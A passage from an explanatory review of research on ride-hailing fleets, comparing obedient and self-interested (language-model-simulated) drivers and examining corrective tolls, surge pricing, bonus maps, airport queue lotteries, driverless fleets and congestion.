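Wang and Fielbaum then replaced the obedient drivers with self-interested ones controlled by a language model called Jev. At each decision, the model received the driver's situation, the fares, requests and idle cars in every zone, and an instruction to maximise that driver's net income. Drivers could turn down passengers and offers, and every 15 minutes while waiting they could drive to another zone without pay. In some runs, the model also received a plain-language account of the platform's rules, like the ones a European Union directive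 will require platforms to give.

Under the anticipatory plan, driver income, platform profit and the number of passengers served each rose by 10–12% with self-interested drivers. Under the reactive plan, driver income hardly changed, while platform profit rose by 4–8%, largely because drivers turned down offers the platform would have had to pay for.

### Where the 10–12% came from

Obedient drivers under the anticipatory plan spent a lot of time stuck in quiet zones, because they moved only when told to and the plan made few offers. Between 6 p.m. and midnight, the share who had been waiting for more than half an hour rose from about 15% to about 40%, although there were plenty of requests elsewhere. When only some drivers were self-interested, fewer than 10% of them had been waiting that long during the evening.

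The anticipatory plan makes few offers because it maximises the platform's profit. For a three-kilometre move to a zone without a shortage, the platform pays the driver $3.24 and earns about $5.20 in commission if the move leads to an extra trip at the average fare of $17.30. It therefore makes the offer only if an extra trip is at least about 62% likely. But the drive costs only $0.69, so the move is worthwhile for the driver and the platform together if the chance is above about 4%, ignoring any passenger the driver misses on the way. A self-interested driver, who keeps 70% of the fare, would make the move unpaid if the chance were above about 6%, which is much closer to the joint threshold than the platform's 62% is.

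Drivers acting in their own interest therefore corrected a plan that was too cautious. Those who left quiet zones on their own earned about $27 more over the next two hours than drivers in the same places who followed the plan, while those who left busy zones earned only $2 or $3 more. Most of the unplanned moves started in busy zones, so they gained drivers little.

When the drivers knew the rules, they accepted 73% of the anticipatory plan's offers instead of 19%, but this made hardly any difference. The platform's profit rose by 0.2%, and the average driver earned $4.70 more for the day.

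The improvement also started from a low base, and only raised the anticipatory plan to about the share of requests that obedient drivers had already served under the reactive plan, with drivers still earning slightly less. None of these fleets was at a system optimum, which Wang and Fielbaum did not compute for Manhattan. They also did not show that the drivers were at an equilibrium, since a language model told to maximise income may not find a best response. They chose the model to represent an assistant that a driver might use, and did not test whether human drivers would act the same way.

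### Three zones where obedience did better

In a smaller test, the same anticipatory plan worked better with obedient drivers. Wang and Fielbaum placed ten drivers in three zones along a line, with commuters travelling one way in the morning and back in the evening. They used Jev to run the self-interested drivers and, separately, Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Income is in the model's own units.

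| Drivers under the anticipatory plan | Average driver's income | Requests served | Own moves per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 5.71 | 59.2% | 0 |
| Jev, rules hidden | 4.77 | 43.7% | 6.3 |
| Jev, rules known | 5.53 | 57.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, rules hidden | 3.34 | 29.7% | 12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, rules known | 5.02 | 48.0% | 6.4 |

Drivers did worse the more they moved on their own. The platform's profit was also lower than with obedient drivers in three of the four self-interested cases. In the fourth, with Jev and known rules, the profit was about 10% higher.

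The plan was better suited to this small three-zone model than to Manhattan. Its forecast used the true average demand from which the researchers had drawn the requests, and with only ten drivers and three zones, it made enough offers to keep the drivers moving. Drivers also lost more by moving independently here, because they could not serve anyone until they arrived, whereas in Manhattan they could pick up passengers along the way.

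Some of the loss probably comes from bad decisions. With the rules hidden, the drivers run by Claude Haiku 5.5 earned 41% less than obedient ones. Crowding might explain some of that, but these drivers also spent much of the day travelling between zones without passengers. When they knew the rules, they moved less and earned more, which suggests that they had misjudged what the platform would do. The rational drivers in the earlier models would not have made that mistake, so the three-zone test can't show how much drivers would lose in a true equilibrium.

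### Obedient drivers beside self-interested ones

A real fleet probably contains both kinds of driver. Wang and Fielbaum reran the Manhattan day with 100 or 250 self-interested drivers and the rest obedient. The next table covers the runs in which the rules were hidden and compares each group's daily income with its income when everyone obeyed.

| Plan | Self-interested drivers | Change for each of them | Change for each obedient driver | Change in requests served |
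|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 100 | +$20.80 | −$4.50 | +0.5 points |
| Reactive | 250 | +$8.10 | −$5.50 | +0.8 points |
| Anticipatory | 100 | +$87.10 | +$2.00 | +2.1 points |
| Anticipatory | 250 | +$70.60 | +$9.60 | +4.2 points |

Under the reactive plan, the self-interested drivers gained mostly at the expense of the obedient ones. When 100 of the 500 drivers were self-interested, they gained about $2,080 in total and the other 400 lost about $1,800. The plan was already sending many drivers to zones where requests had gone unserved, which left few extra passengers to pick up. Each independent move added only 0.13 to 0.27 trips to the fleet's total, including in runs where all 500 drivers were self-interested.

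Under the anticipatory plan, the same behaviour added 0.82 to 1.40 trips per move. The self-interested drivers reached people who would otherwise have gone without a ride, and left slightly less competition in the quiet zones for the drivers who followed the plan. In Madrid, by contrast, the number of parking spaces was fixed, so a driver could gain only by taking a space from someone else.

Drivers gained less by acting independently as more of them did so. Under the anticipatory plan, the gain was $87–90 a day with 100 self-interested drivers and $51–56 when all 500 were self-interested. However many had already abandoned the plan, a driver still following it would have had good reason to do the same. With 100 self-interested drivers, those who followed the plan earned about $520 and those who didn't earned about $612.

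In the two-taxi example, the driver who stayed in zone B gave up one fare so that a colleague could gain six. Obedient drivers in Manhattan also gave up income, by waiting in empty zones, but nobody benefited. A driver who understood this and cared only about the fleet's total would have left too.

### Obeying a plan that is slightly wrong

Following a central plan produces the system optimum only if the plan has the right objective, forecasts demand accurately, looks far enough ahead and covers every driver who matters. Manhattan's anticipatory plan had the wrong objective because it maximised the platform's profit. Singapore's optimiser maximises the drivers' combined earnings, but it relies on a handful of demand samples, a 30-minute horizon and guesses about what unguided drivers will do.

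With 90 passengers an hour in zone A and 40 in zone B, the best plan for the 40 taxis was 26 in A and 14 in B, which produced 88.3 trips an hour instead of 86.7 under self-interest. Even a modest forecasting error can cancel this gain, for example if the planner still expects 90 and 40 but some of A's passengers turn up in B instead, and the drivers know the true numbers.

If 12 passengers an hour shift from A to B, the real demand is 78 and 52, and self-interested drivers would choose 26 and 14 anyway, so obedience gains nothing. If 30 shift, the obedient fleet makes 84.2 trips an hour and the self-interested one still makes 86.7, so the fleet loses more from obeying the bad forecast than it would have gained from obeying a perfect one. If instead 12 of B's passengers turn up in A, the obedient fleet makes 90 trips an hour and still beats the self-interested one.

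Whether drivers do better by following a central plan depends on who is better informed. In Singapore, the central computer tracks almost every taxi, while a driver sees only a few streets, so drivers may do better following even an approximate plan than using their own judgement. In Manhattan, the simulated drivers knew how many cars were idle in every zone and had the same demand averages that the platform used for its forecast. The anticipatory plan was therefore not based on better information that could make up for its narrower aim.

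## What brings self-interested drivers closer to the system optimum?

A central plan works only as long as drivers obey it. A city or platform can instead let drivers choose but adjust their earnings so that each driver earns the most in the zone where the fleet needs them. Economists' standard tool for this is the corrective toll, which charges each driver for the losses they impose on others.

### Charging drivers for crowding

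In the example with 40 taxis, the fleet makes the most trips with 26 taxis in zone A and 14 in zone B, but too many self-interested drivers choose A. At the optimum, each driver in A makes 2.5 trips an hour but adds only 0.69 to the fleet's total, because each one reduces the combined trips of the other drivers there by about 1.81 an hour. Each driver in B reduces the others' combined trips by about 0.97 an hour.

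A full corrective toll would charge these two amounts. Since all 40 drivers have to work in one zone or the other, only the difference affects their choice, so a toll of 0.83 of a fare per hour in A and no toll in B has the same effect. Drivers then keep 1.67 fares an hour in both zones, and none gains by moving.

| | No toll | Operator keeps the toll | Operator shares the toll equally among all 40 drivers |
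|---|---|---|---|
| Trips an hour | 86.7 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Fares an hour for each driver | 2.17 | 1.67 | 2.21 |
| Fares an hour for the operator | 0 | 21.7 | 0 |

The toll collects 21.7 fares an hour to add 1.7 trips. If the operator keeps the money, every driver loses half a fare an hour. If it returns the money, every driver gains 0.04 of a fare an hour, but that gain disappears if collecting and returning the money uses up about 8% of it. Jalota and Tsao's scheme for minibuses taxes the good routes to subsidise the others. Here it would charge 0.29 in A and pay 0.54 in B, moving only 7.6 fares an hour in total.

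Like a plan, a toll depends on a forecast. Suppose the operator sets the toll at 0.83 and then 30 of A's 90 passengers turn up in B. The toll drives all but about 12 taxis out of a zone that is no longer too crowded. The fleet makes 84.5 trips an hour instead of the 86.7 it would make with no toll. Following the outdated plan gave 84.2, so a toll based on a bad forecast does nearly as much harm.

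### Tolls for drivers who plan ahead

Drivers who plan ahead react to a toll before they reach it. In the earlier example, both drivers wait at the station because the second driver can expect 6.5 fares there and only 6 at the hospital. A charge of 0.75 for working in zone A in the second hour lowers that expectation to 5.75. One driver then goes to the hospital in the first hour, even though waiting at the station is still free.

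*Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate such charges for a whole city. In its game, many self-interested drivers each plan a sequence of moves, and a move earns a driver less when more drivers make it at the same time. Like the game with 40 taxis, this one has a potential function, which the drivers' choices maximise.

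Suppose a planner wants at most 26 taxis in zone A and maximises the same potential function with that limit added. The solution includes a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the potential would rise if the limit were one taxi looser. If drivers pay exactly that amount to be in A, they keep to the limit without being ordered to. In the 40-taxi example, the multiplier is the difference between average earnings in the two zones when A has 26 taxis, which is again 0.83.

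Li and colleagues use tolls and subsidies to bring self-interested drivers closer to the system optimum. They compare the optimum with the equilibrium to find the places, times and moves where the number of drivers differs most. For each, they set the optimal number as a maximum or minimum, and the multipliers on these limits become the tolls or subsidies. They tested this on a model of Seattle on a Friday night, in which drivers decide every 15 minutes whether to wait for a rider or drive to the next neighbourhood. With 3,500 drivers, 200 limits brought the drivers' total reward to within 5% of the optimum. They describe the original gap as "discernible".

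The calculation relies on the potential function, so it may not give the right tolls in a real city, where crowding also affects whether a driver leaves with a passenger.

This method also requires the planner to know the drivers' costs. In *Online constraint satisfaction for Markov decision process congestion games*, Li and colleagues removed that requirement by setting tolls through trial and error. The planner posts a toll, counts the drivers in each zone, and raises the toll in proportion to any excess over the limit. If the count is below the limit, the planner lowers the toll, but never below zero.

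Suppose that, for the 40 taxis, the toll in A rises each round by 0.1 of a fare for every taxi above 26. With no toll, 31.5 taxis turn up, so the toll becomes 0.55. Then 28 turn up and the toll rises to 0.75, and after 26.6 turn up it reaches 0.81, close to the correct 0.83. The operator can use this rule without knowing what drivers earn, but it must already know that 26 is the right number of taxis.

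Li and colleagues tested the rule on a model of 10,000 ride-hailing drivers in Manhattan between 9 a.m. and noon, with a limit of 400 drivers in each of 63 zones. Tolls of at most $0.15 per 12-minute step cut the total excess over these limits from more than 200 drivers to fewer than five, and changed the average driver's costs by less than 0.1%. The limit came from New York's concern about road traffic, so the test does not show how close the drivers came to their own system optimum. The rule ran for 500 rounds, which would take nearly two years if each round were a real weekday morning, so a city would have to do most of the adjusting in a simulator.

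### Searching for the toll in a simulation

*Reward Design for Driver Repositioning Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shou and Di, 2020) describes a way to choose a charge without a target number of drivers. A program proposes a charge, and simulated drivers learn by trial and error how to earn the most under it. The program then scores the result and picks the next charge to try, favouring charges that look good or whose effects are still uncertain. The search has to work in few tries, because in the larger of the paper's two tests the drivers took about 38 hours of computing to settle down after each change.

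In the smaller test, 50 passengers in one zone pay $10 each and 20 passengers in another pay $4.90. All 100 drivers go to the first zone, where each can expect $5, and the 20 passengers in the second get no ride. The platform can change this by taking a share of fares that increases with crowding. At the best setting, it takes about 22% in the first zone, which leads 20 drivers to move to the second, and every passenger gets a ride. Total fares rise from $500 to $598, but the platform takes $109 and the average driver's income falls from $5 to $4.89.

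The simulated drivers did not quite reach this result. Each learned to choose the second zone with a probability of about 20%, so the number who went there varied by chance. The charge corrected their incentives but did not determine which drivers should go to the second zone. The two cooperative taxi drivers faced the same coordination problem.

The larger test covers 12,000 yellow and 5,000 green taxis in New York on weekday evenings, with a toll for entering Manhattan's business district. The best toll, $5.10, improved the planners' score by 7.9%. That score is a weighted sum of the share of taxis in the district and the extra subway crowding from people who could not get a taxi, both of which the planners want to keep low.

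| | No toll | Toll of $5.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of taxis in the business district | 32% | 26% |
| Extra subway crowding (index) | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| Average driver's reward | 79.3 | 75.2 |

The 7.9% therefore measures neither trips nor earnings. Drivers earned about 5% less, and in the busiest areas more people went without a taxi. The best toll also depends heavily on the weights. Shou and Di gave the share of taxis a weight of one fifth. The best toll is zero when that weight is zero, and rises to about $10, the highest they allowed, when it is above one half. The method can find a toll for almost any objective, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh quieter streets against passengers left without a taxi.

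### Pay that makes accepting a trip the best response

App drivers choose which trips to accept as well as where to wait. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) describes how drivers refuse trips when prices are poorly matched to place and time. Drivers just outside a high-priced area turn down trips and drive into it. They wait for prices to rise before the end of a big match, and they avoid trips to quiet suburbs because the fare ignores the empty journey back. Some of these refusals help the system. If the platform sends a car away from a stadium five minutes before the crowd comes out, a driver who refuses to go partly corrects the mistake.

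Ma and colleagues' mechanism prices each trip by its origin, destination and starting time. It first finds the plan that maximizes riders' total value minus drivers' total costs over the whole period, then finds prices at which every rider and driver is content with that plan. If a range of prices would work, it uses those that pay drivers least. If a driver refuses a trip, the mechanism imposes no penalty and recalculates from the drivers' current locations.

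They proved that accepting every trip is then a best response at every moment, provided the other drivers accept theirs. These prices act as a corrective toll. A driver earns roughly what one more driver would add at that place and time, rather than the zone's average, so joining a crowd brings no reward.

The guarantee requires the platform to know all demand for the whole period in advance and riders to give up unless a car collects them at once. Drivers must all have the same costs, no preferred districts, and a willingness to work until the period ends. Ma and colleagues also proved that no mechanism with the same economic properties can make accepting trips a driver's best choice regardless of what other drivers do. So a driver who expects others to refuse trips may gain by refusing too.

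Platforms use a rougher tool, surge pricing, which raises fares or pay when cars are scarce. According to Castillo and co-authors, whose work Ma and colleagues review, surge pricing prevents wild goose chases by keeping enough cars idle, and does so better than a limit on pickup distance. The form of the surge also matters, and *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) compares a surge that multiplies the pay for a trip with one that adds a fixed amount.

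Suppose a trip normally pays $1 a minute, a driver never has to wait for the next one, and the current surge will end in ten minutes. The driver is offered a 10-minute trip and a 40-minute trip. If the surge multiplies pay by 1.6, the long trip pays $64. The short trip pays $16, and 30 more minutes at the normal rate bring the total to $46, so the driver refuses the short trip. If the surge instead adds $7.80 to any trip, both choices bring in $47.80 over the 40 minutes, and the driver has no reason to refuse either.

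The fixed amount is exactly right here only because the surge is about to end. If it lasted an hour, a driver could collect $7.80 repeatedly on short trips and would refuse a long one. Garg and Nazerzadeh derived a payment formula that accounts for how long a surge is likely to last, and found that a fixed addition comes closer to it than a multiplier does. Data from RideAustin, a ride-hailing service in Texas, supported this finding. One of the two researchers worked at Uber, whose switch to additive surge drew on this theory.

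Their model follows a single driver, has no locations, and takes the supply of trips as given. It can therefore show how to stop drivers from turning down trips they don't want and leaving them to other drivers, but not how many drivers each zone should have.

### Bonuses on a map

Uber and Lyft also show drivers a map of zones where they can earn a bonus. In *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026), the platform sets a bonus for each zone, drivers decide whether to move there, and the platform then matches them with riders. Some offline drivers also switch on their apps. The platform pays the bonus to every driver in the zone who gets a ride, including those who would have been there anyway.

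Suppose ten drivers in a zone would get rides without a bonus. A $2 bonus attracts three more, whose rides bring in $8 each. The platform gains $24 but pays $26 in bonuses to the thirteen drivers, so it loses money even though the zone was short of drivers. A $1 bonus that attracts two more would leave it $4 ahead. Xu and colleagues' program makes this comparison for all zones at once. It predicts where drivers will go, finds the best matching and the value of one more driver in each zone, and adjusts the bonuses.

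In a case study of New York, this earned the platform 2.38–8.43% more profit after bonuses than the best competing method, though the gain may not reach drivers or riders. The program also relies on a good estimate of how strongly drivers respond to bonuses. In the model, the chance that a driver moves depends on the posted bonuses and not on how many other drivers are moving. A real driver would have reason to worry about how many others are moving, because a driver who doesn't get a ride gets no bonus.

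### Lotteries for airport queues

Airports and railway stations attract more idle drivers than they need, and some wait hours for one trip. Platforms usually put them in a virtual first-come, first-served queue. If an airport trip pays $25 after commission and takes 30 minutes, and a driver could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, joining the queue is worthwhile for waits of up to 20 minutes. If one passenger appears every minute, drivers keep joining until 20 are in the queue, ignoring the delay they cause to later arrivals.

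*Managing ride-sourcing drivers at transportation terminals* (Liu, Yin and Subramanian, 2025) proposes assigning queue positions by lottery. The platform sets a newcomer's odds of joining at the front, middle or back according to the length of the queue and the type of driver. Because later arrivals can be placed ahead, a driver who joins a long queue bears part of the delay that used to fall on others. The twentieth driver's expected wait rises above 20 minutes, so that driver stays away.

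The best lottery provably gives at least as much total welfare as a first-come queue in which the platform keeps adjusting its commission. In numerical tests, the lottery earned the platform slightly less profit than adjustable commissions did, but more when a regulator capped the commission.

The lottery is meant to avoid problems that Liu and colleagues found with other methods. Drivers dislike changing commissions, and when a queue has a fixed maximum length, the drivers it turns away wait in nearby streets. Some studies also found that drivers who learn the waiting time or the demand become more likely to join the queue. But the information boards at Singapore's airport shortened drivers' waits, so the effect of this information probably depends on whether drivers have somewhere better to go.

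The proposal's model assumes that drivers never leave the queue once they join it. A real driver who draws a bad place could quit, or log out and try again, and one who has waited an hour may not accept being overtaken by a newcomer. The platform also has to estimate what each type of driver gains from an airport trip and what they could earn elsewhere.

### Turning riders away to move drivers

A platform can influence where drivers go without changing any price. *Ride-Hailing Networks with Strategic Drivers* (Afèche, Liu and Maglaras, 2023) models two places with unequal demand, such as Manhattan's Upper West Side and Midtown, where about ten times as many taxi trips go one way as the other in the morning rush. It compares a platform that controls both which riders to accept and where empty cars go with one that controls only which riders to accept and one that controls neither.

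When drivers decide for themselves, too many wait in the quiet place. Suppose the busy place is a ten-minute drive away and a driver finds a rider immediately on arrival. A driver in the quiet place will stay if they expect to wait ten minutes or less. If one rider a minute appears there, the queue settles at ten cars.

The platform can shorten that queue by refusing riders. If it turns away half of them, even a queue of five cars means a ten-minute wait, and the other drivers leave for the busy place. Afèche and colleagues showed that this can be the platform's best policy even when idle drivers could serve the riders it refuses. In the example, 30 riders an hour in the quiet place lose their rides, and the platform gains only if the drivers who leave bring in more elsewhere than those rides would have.

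The model gives an upper limit on what a platform can gain from more control, not a forecast. At realistic imbalances that limit is 50%, 100% or more, and it is highest when the number of drivers is moderate. Drivers gain less, because higher earnings attract more drivers, who then share the rides.

To use the policy well, the platform has to know how demand differs between the places, and the difference has to last long enough for drivers to respond. In Manhattan, the difference typically lasts a couple of hours, while trips take 10 to 15 minutes.

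### One owner for the whole fleet

A driverless car goes where its operator sends it, so a company such as Waymo needs neither tolls nor bonuses to direct its cars. In Pilot and Siddig's model of centrally controlled fleets, the operator decides at regular intervals which requests to accept, which cars to send, and which cars to move, park or recharge. The operator maximises fares minus charging costs and a penalty for detours when passengers share a car.

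A single owner of the 40 taxis would divide them optimally between the zones, but would also choose how many to run. Suppose fares are fixed and running a taxi for an hour costs 0.69 of a fare, for owners and independent drivers alike. The owner adds taxis until one more would add less revenue to the fleet than it costs, while independent drivers keep entering until the average taxi breaks even.

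| Who decides the number of taxis | Taxis | Trips an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A single owner | 40 | 88 |
| A planner who counts each trip as worth twice its fare | 65 | 101 |
| Independent drivers who can enter freely | 167 | 116 |

If passengers value a trip at exactly its fare, the owner's 40 taxis are also the best number for everyone. If they value it at twice the fare, the owner runs too few taxis and there are too many independent drivers. Single ownership removes the loss from drivers crowding one another, but the owner still doesn't account for the value passengers get beyond the fare. In this example, the number of taxis matters far more than how they are divided between the zones, which changed the total by only 1.7 trips.

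Afèche and colleagues describe an extension of their model, by Benjaafar and co-authors, to fleets that mix human drivers and driverless cars. In it, a platform whose driverless cars are cheap enough uses them so that human drivers have much less need to reposition.

### Rival fleets

If several companies run driverless fleets, each company controls its own cars but competes with the others as taxi drivers do. *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets* (Chen and Geroliminis, 2026) models two companies that divide their cars between a busy city centre and a second region with half the potential demand. In the model, fares are fixed, more empty cars mean shorter waits, and customers choose between the two companies and public transport.

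At equilibrium, a company with a small fleet puts all its cars in the second region and leaves the centre to its rival. It serves both regions only once its share of all cars passes a threshold.

| Cars in both fleets together | Smaller company's share when it enters the centre | Its cars at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.6% | 38 |
| 300 | 13.7% | 41 |
| 200 | 22.9% | 46 |

In this example, a company needs about 40 cars before it is worth splitting them, whatever the size of its rival, so the share it needs varies a lot.

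Total profit and total trips were both highest when the two fleets were about equal. That seems to contradict the earlier result that fewer, larger companies crowd one another less and a single owner does best. The difference probably comes from Chen and Geroliminis's formula for customer choice, which counts each company as a separate alternative to public transport. Splitting one fleet into two identical ones therefore makes ride-hailing as a whole more attractive in the model, even if passengers cannot tell the cars apart. Chen and Geroliminis note that the result depends on this formula.

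Competition also has a drawback that the formula leaves out. *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, a study of ride-hailing in New York, is motivated by the concern that rival platforms split riders and drivers into separate networks, each with fewer possible matches. Rival driverless fleets could lose trips in the same way as the divided taxi market in Fréchette and colleagues' model, because a company cannot send a competitor's car even when that car is the nearest.

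### Empty cars in other people's traffic

An owner has no reason to count the delay that its empty cars cause other road users, and the crowding models mostly leave out this road congestion. Beojone and Geroliminis (2020), in *On the inefficiency of ride-sourcing services towards urban congestion*, simulated it for central Shenzhen, with private cars and up to 7,000 ride-hailing cars on the same streets. In their simulation, idle cars drive around near their last drop-off until the next request.

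In one model, each extra thousand moving vehicles lowers everyone's speed by about 4.7%, up to 36,000 vehicles. With 30,000 vehicles moving, an empty car that cruises for an hour delays the others by a total of about 1.4 hours. A company with 3,000 of those vehicles bears about a tenth of that delay. A corrective toll would charge the company for the delay to everyone else.

A platform that ignores this delay has an incentive to put more cars on the road, because more idle cars mean shorter waits and more customers. In the simulation, larger fleets shortened journeys only up to a point. Beyond that, slower traffic added more time than shorter waits saved. Beojone and Geroliminis found that travel times could be 37% longer than if the company's aims matched the city's. Encouraging passengers to share rides did not reduce the total distance driven.

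Sending idle cars to parking places near busy areas cut the 37% to 7%. With 3,000 ride-hailing cars and no shared rides, the time these cars spent cruising or driving to a parking place fell from 4,860 hours to 428. Private motorists, who had changed nothing, spent about 2,070 fewer hours (6%) on the road. The shortest average waits became about a minute longer because parked cars were further from the next passenger.

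The simulation uses a single speed for the whole city at any moment, so it can't show which streets benefit. It also assumes a parking space for every car in the fleet. Where street parking is already scarce, the company would have to take spaces from other drivers or pay for a garage, and most of the time saved would go to drivers who are not its customers.
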